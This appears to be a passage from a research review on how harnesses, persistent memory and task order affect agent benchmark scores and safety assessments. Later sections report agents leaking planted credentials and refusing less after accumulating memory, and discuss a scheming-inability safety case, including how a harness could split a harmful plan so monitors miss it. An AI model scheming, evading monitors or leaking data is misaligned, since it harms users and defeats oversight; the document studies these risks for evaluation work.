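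Comparing ranges tends to favour the side with more members, here eight models against four harnesses. It also uses a single number for each model and each harness, so it leaves out any advantage specific to a pairing. Shi and colleagues found signs of such advantages on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks selected from the larger collection. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in OpenAI's Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Kimi K2.6 solved 6.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 8.5% in Terminus-2, a difference of only two tasks. GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 scored below Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which solved 20.7%, but GPT-5.5 scored higher when both models ran in Terminus-2 and when each ran in its own developer's harness.

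### Comparing a new harness with a rerun

Most of these studies don't show whether changing the harness affects the score more than rerunning the same harness does. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested this with seven models and three widely used harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They reran every model in at least one harness, and five of the seven in all three. They divided SWE-bench Verified into 45 hard tasks, each estimated to take a developer more than an hour, and 447 others.

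On the hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Liu and Han also checked whether any harness reliably solved particular tasks. For the two Qwen models, they looked at tasks on which two harnesses had different outcomes in both runs. The same harness solved the task both times in 5 cases, and the harnesses swapped outcomes in 7, about what chance would produce.

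No harness led consistently across the seven models. On the larger task set, which four models attempted, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. That is surprisingly small given how different the two harnesses are. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call and compacts long histories. mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, gives the model a single command-line tool and doesn't manage context. The result is difficult to reconcile with a strong version of the Binding Constraint Thesis, at least for these harnesses.

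Liu and Han found large effects in some pairings of model and harness. On the larger task set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and this lead appeared in both runs. But on the larger set, its scores in these two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would get a misleading idea of how it performs with the other.

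The harness had a clearer effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost difference was only 8%.

A single comparison on a small test set is hard to interpret. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of 5 points about four times in five. They also cite an experiment in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the two runs of each combination never differed by more than one point, which is unusually close agreement by this standard. When Liu and Han reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, 6% to 8% of outcomes changed. At that rate, two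 runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by about two points, and nine pairs of runs would rarely all stay within one point.

Noise is a particular problem for the smallest grid, which comes from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the thesis. They tested three models in the four harnesses that come with tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, running each combination once on 15 tasks. Changing the harness moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. The harness accounted for 2.9% of the variance in individual outcomes and the model for 0.8%. By a rough calculation, chance alone would account for 1% to 2% of the variance with four equally good harnesses, and about 1% with three equally good models. They use the figures only to say that the harness mattered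 more than the model in their sample. Even that seems uncertain, since none of their tests found a statistically significant difference.

### How a harness changes a score

A harness can change a model's score by changing how often it answers, even when the quality of its answers barely changes. On the calculations and patient histories, Wang and colleagues compared how often each harness produced an answer with how well it scored on questions that every harness answered. For eight of the ten combinations of model and task type, scores on these shared questions differed by 0.02 to 0.06 across harnesses, while the share of questions answered differed by up to 0.54. With one model, the harness ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations. A reader who saw only the final scores might conclude that the model was worse at arithmetic in ZeroClaw.

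OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B may have a similar cause. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, an increase that was not quite statistically significant. OpenCode's handling of the limit would not hurt a model that never writes such long responses.

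Scores also depend on the adapter, the software that passes a benchmark's tasks to the harness and collects its answers. In a study that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. If one harness has a better adapter than another, comparing their scores partly measures the difference between the adapters. Network access can also invalidate results. When Liu and Han first allowed it, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the developers' own fix in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked access.

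Wang and colleagues built a harness whose features they could turn off one at a time. Without summaries of older steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on the hospital websites fell from 0.44 to 0.05, because its history exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 attempts. Removing a planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the same websites by 0.18 but left Qwen's unchanged. When the models had to search for a tool and then call it through a second command, Qwen kept trying to call the tools directly by name. On the calculations, it used three times as many tokens for the same score. In these tests, a feature helped only when the model needed it and could use it.

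Task length probably matters most when a run fills the context window and the harnesses handle the overflow differently. In Wang and colleagues' grid, the harness and interaction had their largest share, 40%, on patient histories too long to fit in the context window. Zhang and colleagues restrict their thesis to long tasks, but Liu and Han's hard tasks were long by human standards, and no harness led on them. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of summaries with a reduced input limit. At the models' normal limits, summarising occurred in only 2% to 5% of attempts.

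At the extreme, a harness can do all the work a benchmark is meant to measure. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which a model has to download records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. The original harness retried failed downloads, removed the duplicates and submitted the records itself. In one test, seven models produced identical submissions because the harness made every decision that could have separated them. A script with no language model scored 96.8 on the original leaderboard, while Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5. When the researchers left these steps to the models and compared the submissions with the correct records, the seven models' scores ranged from 0 to 1.

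### Ranking models and ranking systems

A harness that adds ten points to every model has a large effect on scores and none on rankings. Readers who want to know which model is better therefore need to compare the model component with the interaction and can ignore the harness component, as long as every model ran in the same harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, make this comparison for nine benchmarks. They define "inter-scaffold reliability" as the extent to which two randomly chosen harnesses give the same models the same order on the same tasks. With a large number of tasks, the formula reduces to

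model component / (model component + interaction component)

The result is close to 1 if changing the harness preserves the order, and close to 0 if the order depends mostly on the pairing. In the example with models A and B, it is 6.25 / 62.5 = 0.1.

Hardy and colleagues estimate values from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. The estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Still, the variation between benchmarks is a good reason not to apply a harness result from one benchmark to another.

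They also estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks complete systems, each made up of one model in one harness. The estimates range from 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. The same scores can support both results because an advantage specific to one pairing of model and harness is useful information when ranking systems but a source of error when ranking models.

Adding tasks does little to close this gap. Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. More tasks reduce the noise in each score, but they don't show how the models would do in other harnesses. In the example with A and B, averaging over k harnesses divides the interaction component by k, so with ten harnesses the reliability would be 6.25 / (6.25 + 5.625), or about 0.53.

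Hardy and colleagues found some evidence that task-specific differences are larger between harnesses than between models, but Liu and Han found that changing the harness affected no more tasks than rerunning the same one. The choice of harnesses may explain the difference. Hardy and colleagues' data include general-purpose harnesses alongside ones built for a particular benchmark, while Liu and Han compared three coding harnesses that people already use for similar work.

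### What each protocol can establish

Zhang and colleagues accept two protocols for comparing models, locked-harness and factorial. A locked-harness protocol, such as the one behind ARC Prize's Standard results, shows only which model does better in the specified harness. In the example, A would rank first if harness 1 were locked, and B would rank first if harness 2 were locked. Each ranking would be correct for its own harness, but neither would show which model is better in general.

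A locked harness is most useful when people will use the models in that harness or one much like it. But it can hide real differences between models, as the original ComtradeBench harness did. It may also understate what a model could do with better tools, which is a particular concern in safety assessments. Evaluators need to lock the time limits, output limits and network access too. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave every combination in their grid the same limit of 50 steps.

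A factorial protocol runs every model in every harness, with at least two of each. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the variance for each model and harness, the ratio of the averages and the number of ranking reversals. This protocol can show whether a model keeps its lead when the harness changes, and it can separate the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction. With reruns, it can also separate the interaction from noise. Liu and Han recommend reporting a rerun next to every difference between harnesses, which seems the most useful addition to the minimal design.

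The results of a factorial protocol apply only to the models and harnesses in the grid, or to others like them. Two harnesses are enough to reveal an interaction but give a poor estimate of how large it usually is. Cost limits the size of the grid, because every added harness means another run of every model. The costs Zhang and colleagues report for their nine combinations add up to about $216, while Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on sixteen combinations and a far larger set of tasks.

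Disclosing the harness, for example in a harness card, doesn't by itself separate its effect on a score from the model's. If both the model and the harness changed, a reader with two cards can't tell whether a difference in scores came from the model, the harness or their interaction, although Zhang and colleagues write that a reader could. In the example, A in harness 1 and B in harness 2 both score 60, and no description of the harnesses would reveal that each model scores lower in the other harness. A reader could see from the cards that the comparison was unfair, and another evaluator could use the details in them to run the two missing combinations.

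Disclosure also doesn't stop a company from trying ten harnesses and publishing a complete card for the best one, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the ten scores differ only by noise, the best will be higher than a typical one. A card could reduce this problem by stating how many harnesses the company tried and how it chose among them.

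## Experiments over time: memory that lasts beyond one task

Two copies of the same model in the same harness have the same harness card, but they may behave differently if one has a month of notes and the other started this morning. An evaluator of a system with lasting memory therefore has to choose how much of its past to include, as well as which components. Retained reasoning and compaction, which raised Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, work within one task, so the evaluator can still treat each task as a separate trial. With lasting memory, tasks may not be separate trials, because a note from one can change the answer to a later one.

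### Ten tasks and three success rates

Suppose an agent keeps notes while it works through ten equally difficult tasks. Over many runs, with the tasks in random order, it solves the first task 40% of the time, and its success rate rises by 4 points with each task, to 76% on the tenth. If the evaluator clears the agent's notes before every task, the success rate is 40% at every position.

| Success rate | How the evaluator gets it | Question it answers |
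|---|---|---|
| 40% | Clear the memory before every task | How well does the agent do with no history? |
| 58% | Start with no notes, keep them throughout, and average all ten tasks | What share of its first ten tasks will a new copy solve? |
| 76% | Keep the notes and score only the tenth task | How well does the agent do after nine tasks like these? |

The 40% is the relevant figure for someone with a single job, while the 76% is more relevant to a company that plans to keep the agent for months, provided its tasks resemble those tested. None of the three figures shows how the agent would perform on its hundredth task.

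The test with cleared memory is also a control. If the tasks always came in the same order and the later ones were easier, an agent without memory would seem to improve too. Comparing scores on each task with and without the notes removes this problem, and shows that memory adds 36 points on the tenth task and 18 on average.

The results within a run are not independent. The 76% could be an average of 96% in runs where the agent wrote a useful note early and 56% in runs where it wrote a misleading one. An evaluator who runs the sequence once gets ten results from a single history, so they have to repeat the whole sequence to find out how much histories vary.

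### Memory and success rates

In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) kept the model and harness fixed and varied the memory. They ran OpenAI's gpt-6-luna in mini-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, always in the same order. They tested four memory configurations and a version without memory, running the whole sequence four times with each. One configuration, MemGovern, supplies a fixed library of notes about past software repairs. The others, two versions of Mem0 and one of TencentDB, start empty and add notes as the agent works.

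The agent resolved 73.0% of tasks without memory and between 72.7% and 73.4% with it. Every 95% interval for the difference included zero. Xu and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling tasks as if they were independent, which is questionable when notes carry over from one task to the next. But all 16 complete runs with memory also scored within the range of the four without it, 71.8% to 75.0%. Memory raised the cost by 9% to 293%.

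An average over the sequence may understate the benefit at the end, because an empty store cannot help with the first task. In the ten-task example, the gain on the last task is twice the average gain. Even if the gain grew this way, the most favourable interval for the systems that accumulate notes would allow a gain of only about 2 points by the end.

To find out why memory helped so little, Xu and colleagues had another model judge each note that reached the agent. On average, 71.5% to 98.6% of the notes in a delivery were irrelevant, depending on the system, and the agent did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. Across 8,000 attempts, it acted on 714 notes, of which the judge rated 421 helpful and 16 harmful. The judge did not compare these attempts with identical ones that lacked the note, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the success rates, but they suggest that most notes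 did not influence what the agent did.

Memory should help more when the tasks share something that a model cannot know in advance. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built task sequences with this property. In one of them, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table and column names, and it earns a higher score by using fewer queries. Halfway through, a change to the database makes some of its earlier knowledge wrong. They tested each system with and without its accumulated history and calculated

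gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

In the ten-task example, this is (58 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 30%.

Each result is an average of five runs, which may have used different task orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gain of 25.4% when the harness kept the whole conversation, the highest of any system in the study. With a notepad that the model maintained itself, the gain was 18.2%. ACE, a dedicated memory system that maintains a "playbook", was the most expensive and had a gain of only 8.6%.

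A large gain doesn't guarantee a high score. Asawa and colleagues also measured every system against GPT-5.4 without history. On that scale, Sonnet scored 22.3% with the whole conversation but only 3.5% with the notepad. The notepad version probably started out worse than the whole-conversation version, so part of its gain made up for that lower start.

### The order and source of memories

Changing the order of the tasks can change which memory system ranks first. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran four memory systems through 50 tasks from *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) in two orders, three times each. Clin, which stores rules about cause and effect, had the best average in one order and the worst in the other. With only three repetitions, some of this difference may be chance.

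The main *PATH-Bench* experiment has tighter controls. It uses one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with eight memory systems. Yang and colleagues first tested which tasks helped or hurt performance on others when used as examples. They then repeated one "probe" task at intervals among 100 other tasks. In one type of sequence, 70% of the other tasks were helpful for the probe, and in the other type, 70% were harmful. Attempts at the probe never entered the memory. The researchers used 50 sequences of each type and ran each one five times.

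The value of a memory system depended on the type of task. On programming tasks in the mostly helpful sequences, the model averaged 70.2% without memory, 73.9% with a system called AutoSkill and 65.6% with another called AWM. On tasks that required tools, AutoSkill lowered the model's score slightly and AWM left it about the same.

Each sequence began with five helpful tasks. Yang and colleagues used the attempt at the programming probe just after those tasks as the baseline for later attempts. By the twelfth attempt, all eight systems had fallen below the baseline in the mostly harmful sequences, and five had also done so in the mostly helpful ones.

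They tested order more directly with short sequences that had a block of five tasks between successive attempts at the probe. Seven of the eight systems improved when a helpful block followed a harmful one, and five lost some of their earlier gain when a harmful block followed a helpful one. An evaluator could therefore make most of these systems look better by putting the helpful tasks last.

The order of tasks can affect results more than the randomness in a model's answers. For household tasks in the simulated environment ALFWorld, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 from task order and 1.1 from random sampling of the model's output. The corresponding variances are 3.24 and 1.21, so task order accounts for almost three-quarters of their sum.

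No task order is obviously neutral either. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when similar tasks were grouped and 39.6 when they were shuffled. *Speculate with Memory* (2026), which tests a system that predicts an agent's next step, found the opposite for one memory setting, which scored 38.0% when similar tasks were grouped and 42.4% when they were shuffled.

The notes may also come from another model. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra's notes on controlling a robot to other models without changing them. With the notes, Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its success rate over 130 test episodes. But the notes left out some low-level habits, such as closing the gripper fully on an object, and these did not transfer.

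Experience from other tasks or agents can also hurt performance. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that caused errors by copying exact commands from the record of a different kind of task. General advice from the same source was safer. In *XferAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.2% of 301 questions correctly without memory. The paper's method of sharing experience between agents raised this to 52.2%, but every competing memory method lowered it.

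### Leaks and refusals as memory grows

An agent with memory can become less safe without anyone attacking it. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, give the example of an assistant at a medical practice that answers one patient's question with details from another patient's records. They also show that counting such failures over time is not enough to show that memory caused them. They had an email assistant work through 1,867 emails from one employee's mailbox at Enron, the American energy company. Violations mounted even without memory, because Enron was approaching collapse and the emails were becoming more sensitive.

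Their controlled test therefore repeats the same 40 requests after every 200 messages, with the memory frozen so that nothing from the requests is saved. They also run each request without memory. A violation counts as memory-induced only if the response with memory is unsafe, the response without it is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved. They test eight memory designs on synthetic messages from a medical practice and a university registrar's office, and on the Enron emails.

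On the synthetic messages, the violation rate rose to about 30–50% for designs that searched widely through old records. The rate stayed roughly flat, often between 10% and 20%, for a design that kept only recent messages. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built their stress test from requests that at least one design had already failed, so its rates don't estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use. A random sample of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Shuffling the messages substantially reduced the rate for one design but did not remove the trend, which suggests that the amount stored mattered more than the order.

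The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, often raised false alarms. A human reviewer agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that it attributed to memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these mistakes raise the rates equally at every memory length, so they cannot create a trend. Their own figures cast some doubt on this, because the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe responses without memory but 16.5% with it. If memory causes more false alarms, a larger memory might cause even more.

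Another of their experiments measures leaks without a judge. They planted unique fake credentials in the files of agents on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, and checked automatically whether the credentials appeared in the output, saved files or logs. Each of 20 probes involved a saved note describing a workflow that could expose the credentials. They placed between 0 and 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other software work around this note. Leaks increased with the amount of harmless text in all seven combinations of model and platform they tested. With GPT-5.4, the rate levelled off at 10% (two of the 20 probes) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (six probes) on SecLaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase.

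This is better evidence of a trend, although 20 probes is a small sample. The cause is less clear. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a longer memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and that routine notes about settings and services make handling credentials look normal. Replacing the memory with unrelated text of the same length would help to separate these explanations. If the unrelated text had the same effect, the problem would be long inputs in general rather than what the agent remembered.

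Accumulated memory can also change how often an agent refuses harmful instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B before and after it accumulated memory. The agent's refusal rate fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another of the paper's experiments, safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60, so an evaluator who stopped at round 50 would have reported no change.

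### The environment as memory

In all these experiments, the evaluators treat memory as a store that they can empty, freeze or replace. John D. Martin, a reinforcement learning researcher, studies cases in which the environment serves as memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reader who folds the corner of a page instead of remembering its number. They call an observation an "artifact" if it guarantees that another particular observation came earlier. A folded page is an artifact because the reader must have seen it unfolded before.

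A record that contains both observations is therefore longer than it needs to be. Suppose H is a history of m observations, with m greater than 1, and includes at least one artifact. The paper's Artifact Reduction Theorem states that there is a shorter history H′, with m − 1 observations, for which

I(O; H) = I(O; H′)

Here O is the next observation and I is mutual information. The shorter history carries just as much information about what comes next. The proof requires an artifact to be certain evidence of the past. If some pages came from the printer already folded, a fold would no longer prove anything about the past, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent can learn to use an artifact.

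Martin and colleagues tested this with simple learning agents that had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid while seeing only the cells around them. They measured an agent's internal memory by the number of weights it could adjust. An agent "externalises" memory if an artifact lets it perform as well as a larger agent of the same design that has no artifact. In slides for a talk, Martin (2026) adds the condition that no agent of the same size or smaller can perform as well without the artifact.

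They repeated each test with 30 random sets of starting weights. When the shortest path to the goal was visible, a linear agent (one that adds up weighted inputs) with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. By their measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights. Without it, linear agents with fewer than 256 weights could not reach the goal. Landmarks, random paths and a path that veered away from the goal also helped linear agents of some sizes. Small neural networks benefited from some of these artifacts, but not from the misleading path.

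The shortest path is weak evidence of memory, because the experimenters drew it and the agent never had to discover the route. The linear agents with fewer weights also saw less of their surroundings, so the experiment varied capacity and field of view together.

Another experiment tested something closer to ordinary memory. The agent left a gradually fading trail wherever it went, and it received no reward for leaving or following the trail. Linear agents generally earned more reward with the trail, but only the one with 256 weights met the test for externalised memory at the 5% significance level. Neural networks could not learn the task in this changing environment. The experiment shows that an agent can benefit from its own traces even if nobody designed them as memory, but not how often or how strongly this happens in other systems.

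Martin and colleagues did not test language models, but a coding agent also leaves traces. Its comments, test files, scripts and half-finished patches are much easier to read than a faded trail. If an evaluator deletes the agent's notes but keeps its working folder, the next session can recover some of the same information. *EA-Graph* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, allows for this by describing its condition without saved records as a measure of "what the model can reconstruct from the workspace alone".

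Suppose the agent in the ten-task example has worked on the same program throughout. Before the tenth task, the evaluator can clear the notes, restore the working folder to its original state, or do both. With invented figures, the success rates might be:

| | Folder restored | Folder kept |
|---|---|---|
| Notes cleared | 40% | 60% |
| Notes kept | 70% | 76% |

Clearing only the notes lowers the rate from 76% to 60%, so the notes seem to add 16 points. In a restored folder, they add 30. The results differ because the notes and the folder contain some of the same information. An evaluator who wants the agent as it was on the first day has to reset both. Similarly, deleting the note that recommends a script is not enough to remove an unsafe habit if the script is still in the folder.

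### What a tester has to record

A tester should save a copy of the memory's starting contents, including the working folder, and say who wrote them, rather than report only how much was stored. Xu and colleagues found that some of MemGovern's notes overlapped with the discussions and repairs behind the benchmark's tasks. If such notes had raised the score, part of the increase could have come from leaked answers.

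The write rules should specify who can add or change notes, when they can do so, which later tasks can use the notes, and whether the test itself writes to memory. Timing matters because TencentDB updates its notes on timers, which Xu and colleagues shortened for their runs. With the usual timers, a fast series of tests might finish before the notes from earlier tasks were ready.

A memory system's written rules don't show what the model received. One version of Mem0 could share notes between projects, but the agent never requested notes from other projects, so in practice both versions had the same notes available. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) recommends reporting what the system stored separately from what it delivered to the model, along with the task's outcome and the work needed to manage the memory.

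The tester should report which things they reset, such as the notes, the folder and any memory on the provider's servers, and whether they reset them before each task or only before each sequence. Someone who reads only "memory cleared" cannot tell which of the table's two top cells a score belongs to.

The last item is task order. Xu and colleagues used one order for all their runs, so the spread of their results doesn't include the effect of changing it. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) also uses a single order for most of its experiments, because every new order means running the whole sequence again. Even ten tasks can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so testers can try only a few. They should report which orders they used and how many times they ran the full sequence in each.

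## Safety assessments: which system is the claim about

A developer deciding whether to release a model has test results for a handful of systems that combine it with scaffolding, tools or memory, and the people who get the model will build many more. A buyer who relies on a score for the wrong system may waste money, but the same mistake in a safety assessment can lead a company to release something dangerous. Some researchers conclude that safety claims should rarely be about models, but a developer who publishes weights has little besides the model to assess.

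### The email and the attachment

In March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. One of their examples is phishing. A phishing email might remind an employee of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment, in the same words an honest colleague could use. The harm comes from the attachment, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse much ordinary office work, but if it writes them, it helps the attacker without breaking any rule it learned in training.

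In Ryan's terms, the minimal macrostate of the attack includes both the email and the attachment, so nobody can find the attack by examining the email alone. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, such as email scanners and website blocklists.

They apply the claim mainly to misuse, and think it holds less strongly for accidents, bias and other failures. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. And they don't regard testing or training models for safety as useless.

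Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they also want models to refuse some requests.

A more serious objection starts from their premise that harm depends on context. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control of that context, because anyone can copy the weights into a harness that no evaluator has seen, with tools that did not exist when the tests took place. The AI company Thinking Machines points out in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that release is irreversible, and argues that a developer must consider both the model and the ecosystem it enters. On this view, a developer has to judge the model by what it could do in any system that might plausibly be built around it.

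This gives the model a property, the range of things that systems containing it can do, but doesn't by itself make the model safe or dangerous. That range matters most when the decision is about the model alone, as when a company publishes the weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can add a filter or close an account later, so it can reasonably rely more on the deployment, provided nobody steals the weights.

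When a model's weights are published, other people may change the model itself. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on open protein models whose developers had filtered the training data for safety. It found the filtering effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who has the weights. A safety assessment of the original weights therefore has to consider how others could modify them.

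The word "plausible" also needs a limit. If a harness already contained a finished cyberattack, almost any model could launch it, just as a script with no language model scored nearly as well as the best models on the original ComtradeBench. Evaluators can check what the model adds by running the same harness with an older model, or with none. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that evaluators assess "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible.

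### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

Let C be the set of plausible composites that contain a model M, with different harnesses, tools, memories and budgets. Let s(c) be the success rate of composite c on some dangerous task, and t the rate that would cause concern.

- M can do the task if s(c) ≥ t for at least one c in C.
- M cannot do the task if s(c) < t for every c in C.

One good demonstration can establish that a model can do something. A claim that it cannot is about the highest success rate across all the composites that include the model, and testing a few gives only a lower bound on that maximum. If the best of five harnesses succeeds 12% of the time, a sixth might succeed 60% of the time. The second claim therefore needs a wider boundary, which includes whatever a user or attacker could add, and a harder search for the maximum within it, known as elicitation. Evaluators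 can't replace this search with a fixed safety margin, because the effect of changing the harness ranged from almost nothing to tens of points in the benchmark experiments.

Chance makes the second claim even harder to support. If a composite succeeds in 20% of runs, an evaluator who runs it 12 times has a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of seeing no success. An attacker who tries 12 times has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Even for a single harness, a dozen failures leave considerable doubt about whether the composite can succeed.

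AISI's hardest cyber test so far, Zero Energy, simulates a well-defended company network, and a model has to gain control of part of it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI describes the results as minimum capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI also thinks that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve them. Sol's failures in this setup likewise don't show that it could not succeed in another.

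The time limit could have changed the result too. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per success. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, no more than five of the 11 successes would have counted, and the model would have appeared to fail more often than it succeeded. An earlier AISI study of computing budgets found that raising the usual caps changes both the measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move.

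A successful attack in a test also supports a claim only about the setup tested. A mistake in the setup of Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. The network had automated defences but no human or AI team responding to attacks. The tests therefore show that the Astra models can defeat this network from this starting point. AISI plans to test an outside and an inside starting position separately in the next version. The deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

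Developers have mixed incentives to search for a model's maximum capability. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that builds the strongest attack harness it can may discover a misuse it cannot prevent, and would then have to admit it was releasing the model anyway. A weak harness produces a more reassuring result. They therefore want outside groups to lead this testing, though they add that those groups have their own interests. Readers can't tell from a low score whether the model lacked the ability or the evaluator stopped looking too soon, unless the evaluator describes the search.

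### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model is incapable of severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines that argument using methods from industries such as aviation and rail. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind.

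DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its situation, such as how people monitor it. Tests on related tasks suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through misalignment.

The top-level claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y". Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether this meant the weights, the model with a harness, or the whole deployment with its staff. They infer that the argument mostly treats the system as a base model that turns prompts into outputs, plus people who check its work. To show what they think is missing, they described a realistic deployment with 11 components in four layers.

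| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| People in charge | Whoever sets the task; whoever reviews the work and can intervene |
| Harness | The agent loop; the assembly of prompts and context; memory |
| Model | The language model itself |
| Control and execution | Access rules; the gateway to tools; safety monitors; logs; procedures for responding to incidents |

By their account, DeepMind's evaluations test only the language model. The other ten components help determine what the model can observe and do, what evidence reaches people, and whether anyone stops a harmful action in time.

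These components matter to the argument because they can supply the abilities that the model lacks. A system prompt may tell the model where it is running, and memory can collect further details over many sessions. A model that cannot work out its situation in a single test may then have the information anyway. The harness can also divide a harmful plan into small actions, none of which looks suspicious to a monitor. The composite could have both abilities even if the model on its own had neither, so a failed test of the model doesn't establish the second step for the deployment. (Memory can also change how often an agent refuses harmful instructions, as the experiments with accumulated notes found.)

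Barrett and colleagues also dispute the first step, using the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Nobody had hidden anything, but ordinary controls failed to catch the fault, and the update had privileged access to those machines. The example suggests that access can matter more than stealth, and access is a property of the deployment rather than of the weights. The example is a weaker reply to DeepMind's narrower argument, which is about scheming, but the top-level claim covers any severe harm.

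The reviewers judge that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these particular tasks, and only weakly support the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in deployment. That seems fair, but they ran no experiment showing that a harness would give Gemini the missing abilities. They also deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, a technique meant to counter the bias of whoever wrote the safety case. Their objections therefore show a gap in the safety argument but don't establish that the deployment was dangerous.

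DeepMind had anticipated part of the problem, acknowledging that poor elicitation or later improvements in harnesses could make its negative results wrong. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it as research. This matters because someone approving a deployment needs to know which system they are approving, while a research paper can leave the harness unspecified.

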